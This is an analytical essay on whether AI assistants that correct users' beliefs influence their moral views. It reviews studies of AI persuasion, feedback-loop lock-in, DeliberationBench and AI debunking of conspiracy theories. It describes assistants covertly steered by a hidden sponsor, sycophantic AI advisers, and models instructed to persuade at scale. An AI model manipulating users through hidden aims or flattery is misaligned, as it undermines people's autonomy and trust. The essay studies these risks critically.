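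Suppose a charity opposed to the death penalty secretly pays for a free letter-writing assistant and has it tell every supporter of executions about the committee's findings. Ruth reads an accurate sentence and assumes the assistant included it because her letter made an unsupported claim. In fact, the charity wanted her to stop supporting executions. By the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation. If Ruth had read the same sentence from an assistant that flags unsupported claims on any subject, her assumption would have been right and nobody would have manipulated her.

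Susser and his co-authors also hold that the manipulator must intend to hide the influence. If a developer's training data made an assistant dwell on crime rates and nobody at the company had noticed, Ruth would not have been manipulated, though the effect on her could be just as large. Critics who worry mainly about scale should therefore avoid resting their whole case on manipulation.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that it is sometimes overt, and nagging and guilt trips are examples. This matters little to the critics' argument about the charity's assistant, because that argument requires only that hiding one's purpose can be enough for manipulation.

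Noggle's own account of manipulation gives the critics less support. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant of its kind. In 1996, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person should attend to considerations in proportion to their relevance. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals. If the charity's assistant only corrects Ruth's belief about deterrence, it brings her closer to the ideal for beliefs, so the charity hasn't manipulated her even though it hid its purpose.

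The charity's assistant might go further and spend the rest of the conversation on wrongful convictions, until Ruth can hardly think about anything else. For Noggle, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards that preoccupation as a fault. If the charity's staff sincerely believe that wrongful convictions deserve that much attention, they aren't manipulating Ruth. A consultant who ran the same program for a fee, and privately thought the emphasis absurd, would be manipulating her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard instead. Applying it requires knowing how much wrongful convictions really matter compared with giving murderers what they deserve, which is part of what Ruth and the charity disagree about. So an outsider can't judge whether the charity's emphasis is manipulative without knowing what its staff believe or taking a side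 on the death penalty.

Defenders of correction can reply that Ruth keeps control as long as she can check what she reads. She can look up the committee's report, or ask the assistant for the best case on the other side, which takes less effort than buying a second newspaper. This is a good reply if she suspects that there is another side. But checking each sentence would only tell her that it is true. To notice the emphasis, she has to realise that someone might have chosen it, and the critics say that she won't. They have a little evidence for this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 people's moral judgements shifted in the direction a chatbot was instructed to push them, and that they rated it no more convincing than a neutral one, though these ratings are only an indirect measure of whether they noticed.

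### The same facts in different frames

If emphasis can influence people without any false statement, two chatbots that give the same facts but appeal to values in different ways should lead people to different conclusions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 336 American adults in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Participants rated how much the United States should spend on defence on an eight-point scale, talked to one of three chatbots, and rated it again. According to the researchers, all three chatbots gave the same accurate budget information. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one stayed neutral.

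On average, support for defence spending rose by 0.18 points after a conversation with the chatbot that favoured more of it. It fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured less, and by 0.25 points with the neutral one. Only the pro-spending chatbot's effect was statistically significantly different from the neutral chatbot's.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the frame as cleanly as the researchers suggest. They instructed the two partisan chatbots to convince the user and to draw on fiscal conservatism without naming it. They gave the chatbots no fixed list of facts, so the two may have chosen different ones. Because both appealed to fiscal conservatism, participants could have moved in opposite directions without changing their values. Someone who dislikes waste can see a large army as wasteful or see cuts as a false economy. The results are better evidence that a chatbot's hidden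 aim can influence people's verdicts than that it can change their underlying values.

Some participants may also have resisted the chatbot's message. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the anti-spending chatbot, 12 ended up wanting higher spending, which the researchers saw as a backlash against a message that conflicted with the participants' values. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also moved that way, so most of these shifts might have happened without the anti-spending message.

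### AI against expert human persuaders

Teachers and campaigners also have aims, so the critics' case is stronger if an AI can pursue an aim more effectively than they can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released as a preprint in June 2026. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

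In the main experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by giving information.

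| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift beyond the comparison group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research | 8.3 |
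| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool that let them study and practise against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The top performers in every group except the ordinary panel members competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human did better than the AI's average. Among listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

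The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average shift in attitude very closely.

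The researchers also tested whether an AI could change behaviour. They instructed it to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a conversation with the AI or a professional canvasser, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the comparison group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results weaken the reply that listeners keep control because they can check the claims. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take well over an hour. Listeners' feeling that a partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

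But these AIs were instructed to win people over to one side, unlike most assistants that correct a mistake. The experiments show how someone could use the technology to persuade people, but they provide little evidence about the effect of an ordinary correction. In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much listeners' agreement with each proposal changed. That measure can't show whether listeners applied their existing values to new facts or came to weigh those values differently.

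The effects also shrank. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was small but still measurable. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared by about four and a half months after the experiment. Many people talk to an assistant every day, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

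### How many people a few systems reach

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. No human teacher or newspaper has a comparable audience.

If AI assistants reach 1.2 billion people a week and correct 1 per cent of them on a factual point behind a contested moral question, they correct 12 million people. If 5 per cent of those people change their verdict as a result, 600,000 have changed their minds. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured the two percentages. With 900 million users, the total would be 450,000. If assistants corrected only one person in a thousand of the 1.2 billion, and only 1 per cent of those changed their verdict, it would be 12,000. If changes of verdict faded as fast as the attitudes in the persuasion experiments, fewer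 than 90,000 of the 600,000 would remain after ten months.

The total also matters less than the direction. If half of the 600,000 moved each way, public opinion would stay where it was. If 60 per cent moved one way, that side would gain 120,000 people on balance. Suppose that 60,000 teachers had each changed ten people's minds instead, six in one direction and four in the other, with the favoured direction varying at random between teachers. Each teacher would be as biased as the AI, but because they wouldn't share a bias, their effects would nearly cancel out, and the overall gain for one side would typically be about 500 people.

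Defenders of correction can answer that agreement is good when people agree on something true. If a billion people learned from one source that smoking causes cancer, nobody would wish they had learned it from 60,000 sources that made different mistakes. Shared true beliefs are a public good, because people who accept the same facts can argue about what to do. If most people want punishment to prevent crime, a true account of deterrence ought to move their views in the same direction. The critic has to show that something other than the evidence is causing the shift.

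This reply is convincing for individual facts but less so for the choice of which facts to emphasize. If every popular assistant discussed the death penalty mainly in terms of crime rates, the public could come to think of punishment as a question about crime rates, as Ruth did in the earlier example of moral drift. The facts they learned might all be true, and they might all agree on them, but many people would have stopped asking what murderers deserve.

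Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI could improve on what people would otherwise hear. Cheap and persuasive systems might also help small charities compete with richer opponents. But the companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for, so they would influence public debate even if every campaigner had equal access.

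### The lock-in hypothesis

Language models also learn from the public they talk to, because developers train them on what people write and on which answers people prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this creates a feedback loop. A model picks up people's beliefs and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. Developers then train the next model on what those users write. The researchers predict that this will eventually lead to "lock-in", in which a population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change with opposing evidence.

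They illustrate the problem with a mathematical model. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each regularly makes a noisy measurement of it. The people tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines their reports and sends back the result. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what that person told the AI earlier. So everyone counts some of the same evidence twice, reports back with too much confidence, and counts it again in the next round.

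Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A piece of confidence that travels from the people to the AI and back again is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo weakens with each round trip, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements accumulates only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer.

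With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the number is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the echo dies away. With both weights at 0.11 it is 1.21, and after twenty round trips the echo is about 45 times its starting strength. So the loop can cause trouble even if people don't trust the AI very much. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each voice as a group grows, so hundreds of millions of users don't guarantee lock-in. They also leave out influences that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire from sources other than human opinion.

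They then tested the idea in two ways. First, they simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and gave each an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which based its answers on the group's opinions. On all four questions, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows the loop can make language models agree with each other, but real people have other sources of information and are probably more stubborn.

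For the second test, they analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations from 167,062 people who used a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever the site switches to a newer version of the model trained on more recent human data.

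The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They describe this evidence as preliminary and aren't sure what caused the drops. People who bring up a narrower range of topics with a chatbot also don't necessarily hold more similar opinions.

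Lock-in is a plausible danger, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening. The mathematical model does give defenders of correction a useful distinction between bringing in outside evidence and repeating users' opinions back to them. The committee that reviewed the research on deterrence relied on studies of murders and executions, so an assistant that passes on its findings brings in evidence that users' own opinions didn't produce. An assistant that tells Ruth what most people now think about the death penalty might be repeating an opinion that it helped to create. The people in the model also always have measurements that could, under the right conditions, bring them back to the truth. But nobody can measure how much desert should count against deterrence, so a public that had drifted into a shared answer would find it much harder to discover a mistake.

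## The view that the manner of correction decides

If nobody can measure how much desert should count against deterrence, it is hard to judge a correction by whether it moved Ruth towards the right verdict on the death penalty. Some people therefore judge the correction by how the AI made it. On their view, whether the assistant treated Ruth properly does not depend on which opinion she ends up with. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty could both accept this standard, because it favours neither verdict.

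### Five conditions for a legitimate correction

A full version of the view has five conditions:

1. The person asked for the correction, or for help that would normally include it.
2. She knows what the people behind the AI want it to achieve.
3. She can check the evidence.
4. The AI applies the same standard to errors on every side of the question.
5. She would endorse the change in her view if she learned how it came about.

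Ruth asked for help with a letter to a newspaper, not for an opinion on deterrence, but people who want that kind of help usually want to know if the letter makes a claim the evidence doesn't support. If she had mentioned deterrence in passing while asking for a recipe, the assistant would have had less reason to discuss it. Allowing only corrections that people request would rule out most of the useful ones, since people seldom ask about beliefs they feel sure of.

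Disclosing the aim deals with the worry about hidden influence, but it may not protect people much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on AI advisers that flatter users and agree with them too readily. A label that only disclosed that the adviser was an AI changed neither people's opinion of it nor their susceptibility to its advice. More detailed warnings about the flattery and its effects changed people's opinion of the AI but didn't reliably weaken its influence. The researchers suggest that labels may act on people's considered judgement of a system, while flattery works by making them feel understood.

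That study concerned flattery, and saying "this is an AI" is not the same as stating an aim. Still, it suggests that the reason Ruth changes her mind matters. If the committee's evidence convinces her, nobody should want a disclosure to undo that. But if she is swayed by the assistant's kindness, the disclosure may satisfy the condition and make no difference.

Ruth can check the claim about deterrence by reading the committee's report. But she couldn't check every claim if an AI made dozens in one conversation, so the condition helps her little unless the AI makes few claims and gives a source for each.

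An assistant that applies the same standard to every side may still correct one side more often. Suppose it helps with 1,000 letters in favour of the death penalty, of which 300 contain a false claim, and 1,000 letters against it, of which 100 do. If it flags four out of five false claims whoever makes them, it will correct 240 supporters and 80 opponents. An assistant that corrected 80 people on each side would leave 220 false claims by supporters uncorrected and only 20 by opponents, yet it could seem fairer to someone who saw only the number of corrections.

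The condition about endorsement is the hardest to apply. Suppose Ruth learns that a charity opposed to executions secretly paid for her assistant. She may be angry with the charity and still accept what she learned, because the committee's report has the same contents whoever showed it to her. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), a philosophy article, argues that a bad origin doesn't by itself discredit a view. A critic also has to show that the origin affects how well the view would survive fair scrutiny. So Ruth has reason to complain about the charity and to reconsider the question, but not necessarily to return to her old opinion.

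It also matters when someone asks her. If the conversation has made Ruth care less about desert, she may approve of it afterwards because she no longer values what she lost. If asked beforehand, she might reject any conversation that would end with her opposing executions, however good the arguments. It is better to ask her in advance which methods of changing her mind she would accept. She might be happy to change her mind after reading a review of the research, but not after an hour in which someone talked only about wrongful convictions.

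### The artificial moral advisor

Some philosophers have designed AI systems with such conditions built in. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that works out what the user's own principles imply. For example, a shopper who tells the advisor she cares about animal welfare would learn which eggs she should buy. The advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do."

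The proposal adapts Firth's ideal observer so that the user's principles determine which facts are relevant. This answers part of the critics' complaint, because the facts Ruth hears would depend on what she said she cared about. If she couldn't state her principles, the advisor could ask what she thinks about different cases and infer them from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts.

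In the death penalty case, Ruth would enter her principle about preventing murders, and the advisor would look up the research and find it inconclusive. Giubilini and Savulescu expect software to be better than people at calculating the expected results of an action, but here it would lack the probabilities it needs. If Ruth counts every death equally and thinks an execution has a one in five chance of preventing three murders and otherwise prevents none, each execution takes one life and saves 0.6 on average. If she thinks the chance is one in two, it saves 1.5. The committee's report gives her no reason to prefer either probability.

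An honest advisor would have to ask her which side should bear the burden of proof. The advisor would give different advice to her neighbour, who believes that murderers deserve to die. It might leave out deterrence and tell him how often courts convict innocent people, which someone who thinks punishment should be deserved has reason to care about.

But Giubilini and Savulescu don't leave everything to the user. They would have a panel of moral experts build in limits to stop malevolent people from using the advisor for bad ends, and they suggest that it might avoid giving advice about killing people. They had in mind people who might kill someone themselves, so whether the limit covered a letter about executions would depend on how the experts drafted it. An advisor that refused to discuss executions would be no use to Ruth. One that could advise her against them but never in favour of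 them would be taking a side, whatever she told it.

The advisor's respect for her principles is also provisional. Giubilini and Savulescu reject ethical relativism and describe an advisor that starts from the user's own moral code as a first step away from relativism. The advisor might suggest other values, tell her what moral leaders had chosen in similar situations, or use personal stories to engage her empathy. Ideally, they write, it would be a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". Someone would have to tell Ruth about that aim, or she would assume the advisor was only working out the consequences of her own views.

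### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that users of such an advisor would be too passive. After choosing their values, they would only have to accept or reject its conclusions, without understanding how it reached them. They would have little reason to question those values, and if the machine stopped working, their decisions might be no better than before. Lara and Deckers want the AI to help people reason better, so their assistant has no list of values. The user offers a judgement, the assistant examines it, and the user decides whether to keep it.

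Besides asking questions, the Socratic assistant would supply evidence, point out ambiguous words and logical errors, describe the main positions in ethics, and warn users who were too tired or hungry to think clearly. One of its sample questions, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", is a factual correction phrased as a question.

With Ruth, the assistant would ask why she supports the death penalty and whether her support ultimately rests on deterrence. It might ask what she means by "deter", since executions could deter more murders than no punishment at all but no more than a long prison sentence. The question about scientific basis would be roughly fair to the research, but Ruth could easily take it to mean that executions don't deter murder, which the committee did not find.

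The neighbour's belief in desert would be questioned too, whereas the artificial moral advisor would normally take it as given. Another of the sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" This might make the neighbour think harder, or make him drop his view to fit in, like the man who worried about losing his favourite club.

Lara and Deckers see it as an advantage of their design that users might change their values. This would be influence on values in the strict sense, so someone who objects to all such influence should reject the design. Someone who judges corrections by their manner can accept it, as long as the user knows that her values are up for discussion and changes them because of arguments she can examine.

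Other parts of the proposal fit less well with the conditions. Lara and Deckers expect the assistant to persuade people more effectively than a human discussion partner would, because people trust machines to be free of human weaknesses. They also suggest giving it a personality like the user's to increase that trust. Brandt wanted facts to have their effect without the influence of anyone's prestige, but an assistant that seems infallible and likeable would add a lot of influence of its own.

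Both designs remain proposals. After ChatGPT's release, a researcher told Nautilus that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it.

### DeliberationBench

Researchers can also test the chatbots people already use, but they need a standard that doesn't depend on their own opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on some policies and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and then take the survey again. The change in their answers suggests how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider the policies properly.

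Hewitt and colleagues chose this standard partly because people who disagree about, say, a wealth tax can still agree that this is a fair way to think about one. Participants also tend to learn facts they would otherwise have missed. If they change their minds, it is mainly because they have heard reasons they accept, so the process plausibly respects their autonomy.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants. Some proposals were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules, and one of these was to give every adult $1,000 a month. More than half were about how AI chatbots should behave, for example whether they should seem as human as possible, and none was about the death penalty.

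They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them one of twelve topics and one of six popular models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the chatbot and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, unlike in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They told the chatbots only to keep the name of the model and its maker secret, and encouraged participants to use the chatbot as a discussion partner.

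The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of participants said the chatbot had changed their views. A typical rating moved by 0.94 points, up or down, on the political proposals and by 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

To compare the chatbots with the polls, the researchers calculated the average change for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to do better after the chatbot conversations too. If the two sets of changes were unrelated, a match this strong would appear in about 2 of 100 experiments for the political proposals and 1 of 100 for those about chatbots. The match also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion, but did not appear among the people who talked about travel, so the conversations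 about policy seem to have caused it. The match is unlikely to be an accident, but these figures don't measure how close it was, and individual proposals could still have moved in opposite directions.

The chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together as the polls had. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots, although the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the chatbots.

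Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people hear from others who disagree with them in a deliberative poll but don't have to in a private conversation with a chatbot.

The six models had very similar effects. Only one of the twelve topics, targets for cutting American emissions, showed a significant difference between them. With twelve tests, there is about an 11 per cent chance of at least one result that strong by luck. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, but this had little bearing on how far their opinions moved.

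This is reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's model will push its users in a peculiar direction, but less so for critics who worry about scale. If all the popular models share a slight bias, users can't escape it by switching models.

### What a match with the polls can show

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose what goes into the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and that no one can make this choice from a neutral standpoint. Deliberative polls, the standard for judging AI, therefore involve the same kind of selection that critics object to in AI. But the organisers of a poll vet the materials for balance, and participants can question experts from opposing sides. Participants also all receive the same materials and can argue about what is missing, whereas a chatbot user sees only her own conversation.

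Matching the polls also doesn't show that an AI influenced people in the right way. Hewitt and colleagues call DeliberationBench procedural because it is meant to assess how people change their views, but they measured the result of that process, which is how far opinions moved and in which direction. Suppose a deliberative poll on the death penalty reduced support for it. The charity's assistant, which hid its purpose from Ruth, would match the poll closely, while an open and careful assistant that left most people's opinions unchanged would not.

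Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI may change minds in quite different ways than a group discussion does, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. An AI might also do better than a poll, for example by giving people relevant information that the briefing materials left out, and score worse because it moved people away from the poll's result. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large mismatches case by case, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model. That seems the best use of the benchmark, since a match is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

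### Fair procedures and bad verdicts

Even a correction that meets all five conditions can lead to a bad verdict. Suppose the official who cancelled disabled people's pensions after an assistant corrected his mistake about their work had asked it to check his report, known its purpose, read the sources and, on reflection, been glad of the correction. Suppose too that the assistant corrected mistakes in everyone's reports by the same standard. People who needed their pensions would still have lost them, even though the assistant had treated the official fairly.

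Someone who judges corrections by their manner can reply that a procedure may be the right one to use without always producing the right result. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure. Having the person who cuts a cake choose last guarantees an equal division. A criminal trial aims to convict only the guilty but sometimes fails. A fair lottery has no correct winner apart from whoever wins, so the procedure alone makes the outcome fair.

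If legitimate correction is like a trial, defenders of this view need evidence that it leads to better moral judgments more often than other kinds of correction do. They could compare people who receive the same facts from a source that is open about its aim and from one that hides it, but they would still need an independent way to tell which judgments are better.

If moral progress is more like the lottery, they don't need that evidence, because following the right method is what makes a change an improvement. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* calls this pure proceduralism and examines a version by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Kitcher imagines a conversation among everyone a decision could affect, in which all have the best available factual information and treat one another sympathetically and as equals. On his account, a change in moral practice is progress if people would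 keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

On Kitcher's account, a moral change counts as progress when it comes from the right method, and that method requires accurate facts. Some beliefs that have held back moral change, such as the belief that slavery was natural or inevitable, were factual errors that well-informed participants would not hold. An assistant that corrects such errors helps people meet one of the conditions for moral progress, but not the others. When the official revised his report, nobody asked the people who were about to lose their pensions, and Ruth's conversation with her assistant includes neither prisoners on death row nor the families of murder victims. A proceduralist can therefore criticise the official's decision without first settling what the right policy is.

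*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises two problems for this position, one of which is to explain why progress matters. Kitcher thinks morality began as a way for early humans to live together despite their limited concern for one another. But it always makes sense to ask whether solving that problem is all morality is for, and anyone who answers by appealing to a further moral standard has given up the claim that the method is enough. The article nevertheless leaves the position open. A piece of paper is money because people treat it as money, and moral truths might likewise depend on something people do together.

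The other problem arises when nobody complains. Women in a patriarchal society may accept the limits on their lives as natural, and sympathetic men may take their silence as agreement, so the conversation that would challenge those limits never begins. Kitcher proposes that societies regularly review such restrictions even if no one objects to them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that a pure proceduralist has no grounds for requiring this, because without a complaint there is no problem for the procedure to solve. People usually learn that something is wrong because someone tells them, and an assistant that corrected only the beliefs people asked it to check would never tell them unprompted.

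## Whether AI dialogues change factual beliefs lastingly, and whether truth is what persuades

An assistant can improve or steer Ruth's view of the death penalty only if she believes what it tells her and keeps believing it. Researchers have mostly tested this on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that people hold such theories to meet needs, such as feeling in control or unique, and that evidence would therefore do little to change their minds. If an AI can talk people out of a belief like that, it can probably correct a mistake about crime rates too.

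### The debunking dialogue step by step

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people who think that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have quite different reasons, and a leaflet that answers one of them will miss the other. A language model can answer whatever the person brings up. The researchers tested this in two experiments with American adults and GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. A dialogue went like this:

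1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, in their own words, and then the evidence that had led them to believe it.
2. The model condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.
3. The model received the person's reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief.
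4. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words.
5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. A control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

In the first experiment, belief in the chosen theory fell by 21 per cent among people who had the debunking dialogue and by 1 per cent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19 and 3 per cent, a difference of 12.3 points. Someone who began at 80 would end at about 64 on average, still leaning towards the theory. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the dialogue group dropped below the midpoint, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to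 be true as false.

The dialogues worked on nearly every type of theory, including political ones. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell about 11 points more than in the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world. People also came to believe slightly less in other well-known conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned.

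The researchers contacted the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no measurable return of the old beliefs. About 14 per cent of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had fully returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The model was instructed to persuade, so it might have used falsehoods. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a selection of the conversations and judged 127 true and one misleading. About 1 per cent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of drug experiments. Their belief didn't fall, although the model had the same instructions, and the difference from the other participants was statistically significant. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was less able to argue people out of true beliefs.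 But the size of the difference is very uncertain, because only a couple of dozen people had named a real conspiracy.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, attached an editorial expression of concern to it. Journals use these notices to warn readers about problems they are still looking into. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis applied different rules for screening participants from those the article described, and an error in merging code had put spliced rows into the public dataset. The researchers had reported these problems to *Science* themselves and sent a corrected analysis, whose results they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

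One such discrepancy was visible in the accepted manuscript. The manuscript reports that 72.2 per cent of 1,055 people, or about 762, entered the analysis of the first experiment, but its methods section gives the number as 774.

The corrected number of people in the first experiment is 748, according to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the study's public archive, to which they added corrected files on 29 September 2026. With 1,346 people in the second experiment, the screened sample is 2,094. The primary analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 believers in the original abstract. The archive's abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the fall lasted two months. It does not restate the separate results for the two experiments,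 so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points are provisional. It isn't clear whether *Science* has finished its evaluation or published a correction.

Losing about 7 per cent of a sample seldom overturns an effect of this size, but replication is better evidence than a reanalysis by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The original researchers have also reported similar results with other groups. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Participants lost more confidence in their claims when an AI answered those specific claims than when they were simply told the claims were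 wrong. The same kind of dialogue has lowered belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

Nearly all of these participants were paid, and people who find a debunking chatbot on their own may respond differently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had also set up a public website, DebunkBot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the results from visitors who finished a conversation and agreed to share their data. Sixty-one per cent ended less certain of the theory they had described, 23 per cent didn't move and 17 per cent became more certain. The most common single pattern, at 9 per cent, was to begin and end at a certainty of 100. There was no control group, and the visitors were an unusual sample, mostly Democrats and very highly educated. Dollman also suspected that some were trolling the site, which was presented more or less as a dare to keep their beliefs.

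### Which part of the conversation changes minds

GPT-4 Turbo gave people evidence, but it also thanked them for their openness and wrote at great length. Dollman found it friendly in the way customer service is. If the friendliness was what persuaded people, the critics could fairly say that the facts were a cover for another kind of persuasion.

*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, used eight versions of the dialogue to test whether facts are what persuades people. Belief fell when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the AI gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its replies concise. Belief didn't fall measurably when the AI had to persuade people without offering any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational,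 evidence-based approach, though people don't always know what persuaded them. With about 160 people per version, the researchers could have missed modest differences between the versions that worked.

This result strengthens the case for being open about the aim of a correction. The charity that secretly paid for Ruth's assistant presumably hid its purpose because it expected her to resist. If the same pattern holds for beliefs like hers, the charity could have told her its aim and been almost as persuasive. Requiring disclosure would then do little to weaken corrections, but it also can't be expected to protect anyone from an AI whose evidence is bad.

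The AI's prestige might also do some of the persuading, which Brandt's standard would rule out, but people don't seem to need to believe they are talking to a machine to be persuaded. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the dialogues also worked on people who perceived the AI as human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 experiment with the model Claude Sonnet 4, concluded that chatbots lower such beliefs despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

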